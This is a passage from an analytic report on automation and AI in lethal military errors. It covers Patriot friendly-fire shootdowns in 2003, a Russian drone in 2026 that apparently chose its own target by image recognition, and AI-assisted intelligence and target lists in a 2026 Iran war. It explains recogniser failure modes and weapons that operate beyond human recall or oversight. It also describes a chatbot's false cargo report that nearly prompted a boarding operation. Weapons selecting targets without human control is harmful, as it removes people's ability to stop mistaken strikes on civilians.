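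In Central Command's version, the centre ordered a launch. Hawley's version may describe the same order, since readying the launchers amounted to firing them. His account is more detailed and explains more, and he had studied the classified inquiries and discussed them with the officer who led the Army's inquiry. According to Hawley, the battery was in automatic mode and nobody consciously decided to fire. The standby rule had put a human in the loop, but the director did not realise that the order to ready the launchers was an approval to fire.

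The investigators also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, but Central Command decided not to discipline anyone. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

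### Counting the errors

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the ninth was probably a success too. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. They were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, which made them easier targets, but the task force thought their short range still made intercepting them fairly demanding.

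Hawley adds the two friendly aircraft to the same nine engagements and gets a rate of two in eleven, or 18 per cent, which he calls unacceptable. Ding's figure of 25 per cent also counts the F-16, and is less useful because Patriot did not fire in that case.

Both judgements are fair because enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of fighting, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, a very low rate per flight, but these two errors made up almost a fifth of all its engagements. With the same nine missiles, friendly fire would have made up 1 per cent of engagements only if Patriot had shot down about one friendly aircraft per 450,000 flights. With about 60 batteries in the field, the task force estimated that there were millions of occasions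 on which a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error was likely to occur somewhere.

Two losses are too few to give a reliable rate. They also undercount the computer's errors, because they leave out any false missile track that disappeared before anyone fired.

The task force found three main weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the task force's members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The Army had also set Patriot up for heavy missile attacks, with largely automatic operation and operators trained to trust the software, but it faced nine missiles and many friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

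More human control would have helped most in the Tornado case, if the Patriot crew really had a minute to decide. It would have been less clearly useful in the F/A-18 case, because the system reported a ballistic missile, the type of target for which automatic fire is easiest to justify. An operator looking at the same false track might well have approved the shot. Data from other sensors would have helped more. Those sensors had detected most of the real missiles well enough to confirm the interceptions afterwards, so a missile that appeared only on Patriot radars should have looked suspicious. But batteries often lacked the links needed to receive such data in time.

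### Trust and training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how the losses had happened. Vane was worried about what he called an "absolute trust in automation". He described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Hawley's team traced the problem back through Patriot's 25-year history. Engineers had automated one task after another and left operators to handle whatever the computer could not, without testing whether people were able to do this. Trials had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the fault. Crews practised fixed drills and did not learn about the fault in training, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in the most important positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too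 lethal" for crews with such limited training.

Better training might not solve the problem. Hawley became less hopeful that it would, and by 2017 he was no longer sure what adequate training would be. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and an operator who rarely controls the system loses the skill needed to take over. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control. But like Scharre, he accepts automatic fire against saturation attacks.

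Ding puts more of the blame on the way the Pentagon buys software. Officials usually fix the requirements at the start, and soldiers try the system only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. He doubts that more experienced operators would have prevented many accidents, because IFF failures left them little time or information to overrule the computer. This argument is persuasive for the F/A-18 but weaker for the Tornado, because the British inquiry thought that simply waiting would probably have been enough to prevent the accident, and crews can learn to wait. The two explanations also overlap. Soldiers who had used Patriot early in its development might have discovered that its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and crews who knew this would have had a reason to wait.

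### What changed after 2003

After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

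Britain concentrated on the faults in its own aircraft and procedures. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that these changes were under way.

The US Army rewrote some of Patriot's software and tested a new battalion-level control centre, similar to the operations room of an Aegis cruiser. The centre was meant to give more people a wider view of the airspace than two soldiers in a van could have. A 2006 test had mixed results. Hawley reports that friendly fire, and the conditions that lead to it, were still far too common, and the Army's evaluators found that operators' training did not fully prepare them to use the new software.

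By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right. Trainees practised situations like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classifications. But their courses were not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had become proficient. The same kinds of error still occurred when tests departed from the script.

### Kuwait in 2026

Another friendly-fire incident occurred in Kuwait in 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compares it with the loss of the Tornado and with the jet that USS Gettysburg shot down in 2024. The article argues that armed forces with billion-dollar technology can hardly blame such losses on the fog of war.

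The Tornado is a poor example for that argument because the battery had an expensive radar but lacked its communications equipment and some of its IFF codes. The earlier cases also do not show that automation played any part in Kuwait. Gettysburg's captain decided to fire, and the Patriot crew probably launched at the Tornado themselves. To attribute the Kuwait incident to automation, investigators would need to show that a machine first identified the target as hostile or that the weapon fired without a person's approval, and the magazine's comparison shows neither.

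## Drones that choose targets by image recognition in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone without a pilot flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine about 14 kilometres from the front. It crashed into a nearby apartment building and exploded, killing three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that people had chosen the petrol station but left the drone's software to choose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks. Unlike Patriot's computer, which classifies aircraft by speed, course and radio replies, the Molniya carried a camera and a program trained to recognise objects in pictures. Nobody writes the rules that such a program follows, so its mistakes are harder to foresee.

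### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which is based on interviews with Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. The drone was a Molniya, a small, cheap aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. Operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, and it could stay on course by comparing landmarks below with stored pictures of the terrain. It flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals.

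Near the station, the drone failed to get past the apartment building, hit a wall and blew up beside people who had taken shelter there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student. Two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy, later died of their wounds.

Russian forces were attacking petrol stations across the city that month. *Russia's new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright et al., 2026) describes a policeman who ran to help at a burning station and threw himself down as a second drone descended. The acting mayor counted 54 drone hits on petrol stations and four deaths in the 24 days to 27 July. That period includes 6 July, so the explosion that day may account for three of the deaths. Local air defence officials say Russia has mostly tested its autonomous drones on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and say they do not know why.

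### The evidence that no person chose the final target

Three findings support the Ukrainian conclusion, and each rules out some of the alternatives.

| Finding | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna and no radio signals | No pilot was steering by radio | The drone could have followed stored coordinates |
| A Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can process images | The drone was analysing camera pictures | It may have used them only to find its way |
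| Unencrypted code showing which kinds of object to attack | The software could select a target | Only Ukrainian officials have described the code |

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) accepts that a missing antenna proves little, but goes too far in arguing that a drone flying to fixed coordinates would have no use for such a computer. An earlier Russian drone, the V2U, used the same Nvidia module to match camera pictures with stored terrain, which helps a drone navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Kramer that the module "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomy, but the code would be better proof because it shows what the computer was for.

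Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters two other, unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the Times article does not show the remains of the drone that caused the deaths. That drone also crashed before it reached any tank, so nobody saw it select one. This is presumably why the officials say "most likely" when they name its target.

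Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the defence minister, had reported a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna, so Ukrainian officials did not invent this type of drone to explain the deaths. On 9 July, more than six weeks before Kramer's article, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that Ukrainian forces had shot one down. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the V2U also had no equipment for an operator's commands and showed signs of selecting its own targets. All of these reports depend on Ukrainian observers or Ukrainian analysis of wreckage, so they are only partly independent of one another, and Ukraine, as a party to the war, gains from publicity about Russian killer robots. The conclusion is probably right, but somebody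 without a stake in the war should examine the code.

Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killed civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, describes the deaths as the first that Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. That claim is much too broad, since landmines also kill without anyone's approval.

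### What went wrong, and who decided what

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) distinguishes between the operators' choice of the petrol station, the software's choice of an object there, and the drone's failure to get past the building. Nothing published supports the claim that the machine mistook people for a target.

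The most important decision was the operators' choice to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city with no means of stopping it. Perfect image recognition would have made the attack more effective. If everything had worked, the drone would have blown up a propane tank in a place where people fill their cars.

The crash was a failure of navigation, but its cause is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says the drone failed to clear the building, which suggests it flew too low, while DroneXL says it failed to get around the building. A jammed control surface would make this a technical failure, and software that wrongly identified the path as clear would make it a misinterpretation. The designers may also have given the drone no way to detect buildings.

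The software may have identified the propane tanks correctly and flown the drone straight at them with a wall in between, or it may not have found them yet. There is no sign that it mistook the people by the wall for tanks. If its only task was to find propane tanks, the presence of people would not have affected what it did, because a machine must be designed to avoid attacking near people.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the three deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Intent is hard to attribute when a drone roams a wide area, but less so here, because the operators had also selected a particular petrol station and could foresee that people would be near it.

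Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can correct them. Correcting the mistake of 6 July would make a petrol station's neighbours safer but put its customers in danger.

### How a recogniser scores what it sees

A camera picture reaches the computer as a grid of numbers recording the brightness and colour of each point. The recogniser is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it on thousands of pictures with labels such as "truck" or "river". After each batch, a training program compares the network's answers with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first stages of the network typically come to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later stages to combinations of these,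 such as the rounded end of a tank.

When the trained network examines part of a new picture, it calculates a raw score for each category. Many recognisers then turn the raw scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into percentages with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network knows only "propane tank", "truck" and "background". The scores below are invented, but the formula gives exactly these results:

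| Object in the picture | Tank score | Truck score | Background score | Confidence that it is a tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A propane tank in plain view | 4 | 1 | 0 | 94% |
| A rolled-up carpet | −2 | −5 | −6 | 94% |

The carpet matches every category badly but gets the same confidence as the real tank, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, and these are the same in both rows. The 94 per cent means that the object is probably a tank if it has to be in one of the network's three categories, but it does not measure whether the object belongs to any of them.

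Engineers know about this problem and can reduce it. One method scores each category separately, as $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which would give the real tank 98 per cent and the carpet 12. This works for the carpet because its raw score is low, but if the network has learned that white cylinders are propane tanks, a white water boiler on a roof may score as high as a real tank. Training on more examples of "background" also helps, provided that they include boilers. Nobody has published which method the Molniya uses.

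In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune generated pictures that looked to people like television static or abstract patterns, but that a leading image-recognition network of the time assigned to familiar categories with 99.99 per cent confidence. They had searched for such pictures deliberately, so the experiment shows that confident errors can occur but gives little indication of how often a drone would make them.

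Someone also has to decide how high the recogniser's confidence must be before the drone attacks. This threshold involves the same trade-off and base-rate problem as a radar's. The share of identifications that are correct depends largely on where people send the drone. If a recogniser detects 90 per cent of propane tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other objects for tanks, and it searches a whole city where one object in 10,000 is a tank, less than 1 per cent of the objects it identifies as tanks are real tanks. At a petrol station where one object in 20 is a tank, 83 per cent are.

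### Why recognition degrades

An image-recognition system works best on images similar to those it was trained on. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone in Zaporizhzhia was "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Simulation lets engineers produce huge numbers of labelled images cheaply, but simulated tanks look clean and evenly lit unless the engineers add details such as rust, shadows and mud on the lens.

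Fog lowers the contrast between an object and its background. Snow covers the object's colour, and a low sun adds a shadow that may be longer than the object. Damage changes a vehicle's outline, so a network can miss a burnt vehicle, or a drone can waste its warhead on a wreck that looks enough like a working vehicle. Camouflage hides or breaks up the features that the network relies on. People have these difficulties too, but they can often recognise an oddly shaped lorry from the tracks it left in the mud.

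The network may also have learned the wrong feature. If nearly all the tanks in its training pictures stood beside a petrol station's canopy, the canopy itself may raise the score. The network would then pass any test that used pictures from the same collection, and its engineers would discover the mistake only when they tested it on pictures of tanks elsewhere.

Viewpoint matters especially for a drone. A cylindrical storage tank looks like a long bar from above and a disc from one end. Distance also reduces detail. At 500 metres, a camera with a 60-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide covers a strip about 577 metres across, so a five-metre vehicle occupies only 11 pixels of that width. At 50 metres it occupies 111. The picture becomes much clearer as the drone approaches, but the drone then has less time to turn away.

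### What tests have measured

In 2019 Michael Alcorn, Anh Nguyen and colleagues tested how viewpoint affects image recognition by rotating three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, into random positions. A network that easily recognised the objects from their usual angles misidentified them in 97 per cent of all possible positions. Many of those positions, such as an upside-down school bus, are rare on a road, so the figure greatly overstates the error rate there. It is more relevant to aircraft, whose cameras view objects from angles that are uncommon in photographs.

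The researchers also showed the pictures that had fooled the first network to two others trained on the same collection of photographs, and 99.9 and 99.4 per cent of them fooled those networks too. A different kind of recogniser, trained on other photographs, still failed on about three quarters. The shared training pictures were a common cause of the errors, so a vote among the three networks would have caught almost none of them. Newer networks are better at recognising objects from odd angles, but the best of them need more computing power than a cheap drone carries.

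*REOBench*, a test that Xiang Li and colleagues published in 2025, measures how well models designed for aerial and satellite images perform when those images are degraded. It applied twelve kinds of degradation, including haze, cloud, blur and rotation, to high-resolution images and tested the models on six tasks, including finding objects. Performance fell by between less than 1 per cent and more than 20 per cent, depending on the model, the task and the kind of degradation. Models that had learned from text as well as pictures held up better. Because the losses vary so much, a commander cannot tell from an average score in clear weather which model will fail in haze. The test used artificial degradation, so it probably missed some of the ways in which smoke, dust and shadow combine on a battlefield.

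The Ukrainian military has tested target recognition on drones in flight. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial of seven companies' guidance systems. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. A company passed if its drone hit the vehicle in two out of three attempts. Six companies passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

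The published result is good evidence that the technology works, but weak evidence of how reliable it is. A system that hits with probability $p$ on each attempt passes with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. One that hits half the time would therefore pass half the time, and one that hits 70 per cent of the time would pass 78 per cent of the time. If all seven systems hit 70 per cent of the time, six or more would pass about half the time, so the result is compatible with drones that miss three times in ten.

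The trial also measured only one type of error. The ministry reports how often the drones hit the right vehicle, but does not mention any ambulances, wrecks or farm lorries that they could have hit by mistake. A system that attacked every vehicle could therefore pass. This may be acceptable for the way Ukraine says it uses these systems, because a person still decides to strike, but it would be a poor test for a drone that chooses its own targets.

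### The reported test near Bakhmut

Ukrainian drones had killed people without human approval two years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia, according to one Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He told New Scientist about a test in which ten quadcopters flew to Russian positions with no connection to an operator, searched for targets and attacked. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Operators afterwards flew other drones over the area and found that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck", according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

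Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only public evidence, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed them. As a drone developer, he has a commercial reason to present such weapons as effective, but he also had reasons to keep quiet, since Ukrainian rules forbid fully autonomous attacks. Later accounts make stronger claims than he did. UNITED24 Media reports him as saying that the drones hit soldiers, while Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drones killed at least two.

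The result is also hard to interpret. Ten drones made three hits, and the other seven may have attacked the same targets, missed or crashed. "Everything it sees will be killed", Kokhanovskyy said of the system, which suggests that it made few distinctions among the people it found. On a stretch of front that held only Russian soldiers, even a very crude recogniser would nearly always pick an enemy. Its record would look excellent but provide almost no evidence of how it would treat a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. An inspection afterwards could not reveal this either, because it would show what the drones hit but not what they had identified it as.

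Ukraine's official position is hard to determine. UNITED24 Media gives the more plausible account, that software may guide the drone but a person has to verify the target. Small Wars Journal writes that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, but this cannot be quite right, because the defence ministry openly reports that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

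### The case for autonomy under jamming

The pilot of an ordinary drone watches its video and sends commands by radio. A jammer near the target transmits noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the jammer is 500 metres from the drone and the pilot's equally powerful transmitter is 10 kilometres away, the noise reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the commands. The pilot therefore tends to lose control of the drone in the last seconds, when steering matters most.

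Software can take over when a drone loses contact with its pilot. The Decoder describes a video in which a pilot flew a Ukrainian drone to within reach of a Russian tank, jamming broke the connection, and the drone hit the tank by itself. Both sides have developed this ability. Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet-3 drone in 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own drones with it in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) reports that drones that finish an attack alone were increasingly common at the front by January 2026.

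Ukrainians also argue for autonomy because it saves soldiers. Pilots have become prime targets, as Kramer writes, and a drone that needs no pilot exposes nobody at the front to enemy fire. In NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, the former minister applies the same reasoning to combat in general. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". His statement is more a prediction than a justification, but the record since 2023 supports it.

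Jamming is a strong argument for letting software finish an attack, but a much weaker one for letting it choose the target. In The Decoder's example, a person had seen the tank and decided to attack it before the link failed, so the drone only had to follow it. The argument extends to full autonomy only where jamming starts too far from the target for a pilot to see it. Even there, commanders can keep a person in the decision by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio. Both armies fly such drones, but the cable can snag or break and its length limits the range, so it does not always solve the problem.

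Some experts told Kramer that armies should one day be required to use AI in their weapons because it could reduce harm to civilians. An artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit, but a drone with a camera can. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the drone's designers program it to look for. A drone that broke off its attack when it recognised a child would be an improvement on a shell, but the one sent to Zaporizhzhia was reportedly looking for propane tanks.

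### When nobody can call it off

A drone without a link to its operator cannot receive an order to stop. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes more than eight minutes to fly the 14 kilometres from the front to Zaporizhzhia. In that time, an ambulance may arrive, the soldiers at a position may surrender, or the operators may discover that they loaded the wrong coordinates. Scharre measures risk by the damage a weapon can do before somebody corrects it, which in this case includes all the damage the drone can do from launch to explosion.

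An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, but it typically lands within a minute or so, close to a point that a person chose, so there is less time for the situation to change. The drone flies for longer and makes a further choice at the end. It carries only one small warhead, so a single drone's mistake can do limited damage, unlike a runaway missile battery. That limit disappears when an army launches waves of drones with the same software, because they are likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

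Jamming had also given the people under attack a way to stop a drone. Euromaidan Press calls Ukraine's skill at it one of the country's main equalisers in the drone war. Jamming can't stop a drone that receives no commands, so the defenders have to shoot it down. Such a drone also sends no transmissions that would warn them.

Engineers can program a drone before launch to stay within a small area, stop searching after a set time, and come down harmlessly if no object scores high enough. These measures are worth having, and a narrow search area is probably the most valuable because it doesn't depend on the recogniser. But they all rely on forecasts of what the drone will meet. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who wrote in support of a treaty on such weapons, objects that once jamming cuts a drone off, people can influence the attack only through what they did before launch, and that they will have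 shown the software examples of a category but never the actual object it will attack.

Hoskins doubts that a link would help much. He calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. The Patriot crews of 2003 partly support his view. But his objection applies to operators who approve whatever the computer proposes. An operator with live video can also see things the software was never trained to detect, such as the people sheltering by a wall in Zaporizhzhia. It is unclear whether a Russian operator sent to attack a petrol station would have turned the drone away after seeing them.

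The lack of a connection also makes mistakes harder to investigate. Small Wars Journal points out that a piloted drone leaves video and a record of its commands, while one without a connection may leave almost nothing. Ukrainian investigators could say what the Molniya was probably looking for only because its makers had not encrypted the computer. Encrypting it would be easy, and future investigators who recovered the camera and chip would then be unable to tell a recognition error from a deliberate choice.

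## AI-assisted intelligence and target lists in the Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large bombing campaign against Iran. The American military used AI to sort intelligence and suggest targets, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This safeguard was only partly effective. Officials discovered that an intelligence report was false shortly before troops were due to board a Chinese ship, but in another case people approved a strike on a school that killed more than 150 people.

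### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026 the American military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident in September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Four sources told CNN that the military had made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of these two, along with another source, said aircraft were already in the air, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

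Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest summary of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command received information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

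Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding this, but according to CNN's own text, the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the mistake.

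Nobody has explained what made them look. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The analyst's instructions to the chatbot have not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it invented the nuclear link, misread an ambiguous entry or repeated a mistake in the intelligence it received. The Pentagon did not comment. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source and is a judgement about how China would have reacted.

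The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. When military readers see the format of an official intelligence report, they assume that an analyst has weighed its sources. This report used that format, although a chatbot had done part of the weighing. The officers who then planned the boarding all relied on this report, so their agreement added no evidence about the cargo.

The claim was also unlikely to begin with, because very few ships carry nuclear components. Even an accurate chatbot would mostly flag harmless ships, just as most radar alarms in peacetime are false. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would make the claim more likely, but a claim about something this rare and dangerous still needed a second source before anyone sent aircraft.

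Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the incident appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, although nobody has shown that the analyst had contrary evidence and overlooked it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while knowing less about the sources.

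People stopped the operation in time, which counts in favour of keeping them in the decision. They had time to check the report because boarding a ship is slow compared with firing a Patriot missile. They could have checked it before the aircraft took off if the report had stated which of its conclusions came from a chatbot.

### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, occupied a building that had once been part of a naval base. On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported at least 175. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead. President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles, but Iran has no Tomahawks, and a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that American forces were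 responsible.

The school was on an American target list, although it had looked different from a military site for years. Satellite images examined for The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and that it had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. One of the newspaper's sources said officials had identified the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the missiles had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it.

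The American military keeps its potential targets in a central database. Each entry has a number and an office responsible for updating it. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building in Minab had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, says that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

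Newer satellite pictures alone might not have saved the school, although many accounts blame old ones. If the pictures were seven years old, as the New York Times reported, they dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. Somebody also had to compare new pictures with older ones, or ask what the building was now used for. The 2019 analyst had noticed the change, but the military lost that knowledge because two computer systems did not exchange data.

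### What Maven did

Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite pictures, sensor data and intelligence documents in one program. Officers can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, as Albergotti (2026) describes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Anthropic's language model Claude scans and summarises documents within Maven. The Washington Post reported that before the war Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

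AI's role in the Minab strike is disputed. In March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound in Minab was a fixed site that planners had selected in advance. A former senior defence official likewise told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

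Later reporting gives Maven a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also found that Pentagon investigators listed overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated pictures and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats these findings, but its headline goes well beyond them. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, and the retired general David Petraeus could say only that he believed a person had made the final decision.

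The two accounts are compatible. People had left a wrong entry in the database, and Maven probably used it when recommending the site. No published evidence shows that an AI system mistook a picture of a school for a naval building. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplified an existing failure. A site that Maven has located and ranked also looks more thoroughly researched than an old database entry, although both rest on the same evidence.

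No one knows whether the school would have been struck without Maven. The site might have been on the first day's target list anyway, but the list would probably have been shorter. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) put the total at 13,000 within a month.

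Planners had prepared many of the targets long before, so these figures do not mean that anyone had only 86 seconds to review each one. Targets normally go through legal review and need approval from a senior commander, usually a three-star general or admiral. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would also have looked at each site again in the last 24 to 48 hours. But planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, and three people told The Washington Post that older targets might not have received an updated check. A separate, optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target. No published account establishes whether Central Command, which ran the war, used it for the school.

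Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, Keating reports. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. How much these changes help depends on what the software reads. Rechecking the same outdated entry would have wrongly confirmed that the school was a naval building. A search outside the military's databases could have identified the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing intelligence with services such as Google Maps and having a person examine any conflict.

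### Errors that needed no AI

American intelligence made similar mistakes before it had AI to help. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Inspectors then searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that his officers had located the agency by a faulty method, and that the databases meant to catch such errors still lacked the embassy's current address years after it had moved. One intelligence officer had doubted the location and raised his concerns, but nobody stopped the strike.

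The resemblance to Minab is close enough to show that such errors can happen without AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's work on Maven, blames the neglect of targeting as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism. He told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

A defender of AI could also argue that it would reduce these errors. Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to make the mistake made in Minab, because software can read far more material than an analyst can. He compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can cause horrific accidents and still be safer than human drivers. But he notes that automation increases the number of strikes. If AI halved the share of mistaken targets but commanders struck three times as many targets, mistaken strikes would rise by half.

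Evidence that AI has reduced harm is hard to find. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi examined the military's early experiments with Maven in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced harm to civilians. That harm increased after the technology arrived, but this does not show that Maven caused the increase, since the campaign may have changed in other ways.

### Experiments on automation bias

Neither incident can show how often people accept a machine's mistakes, because the mistakes that reviewers correct go unreported. Experiments can measure this. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest one on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer and could change it after seeing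 advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system.

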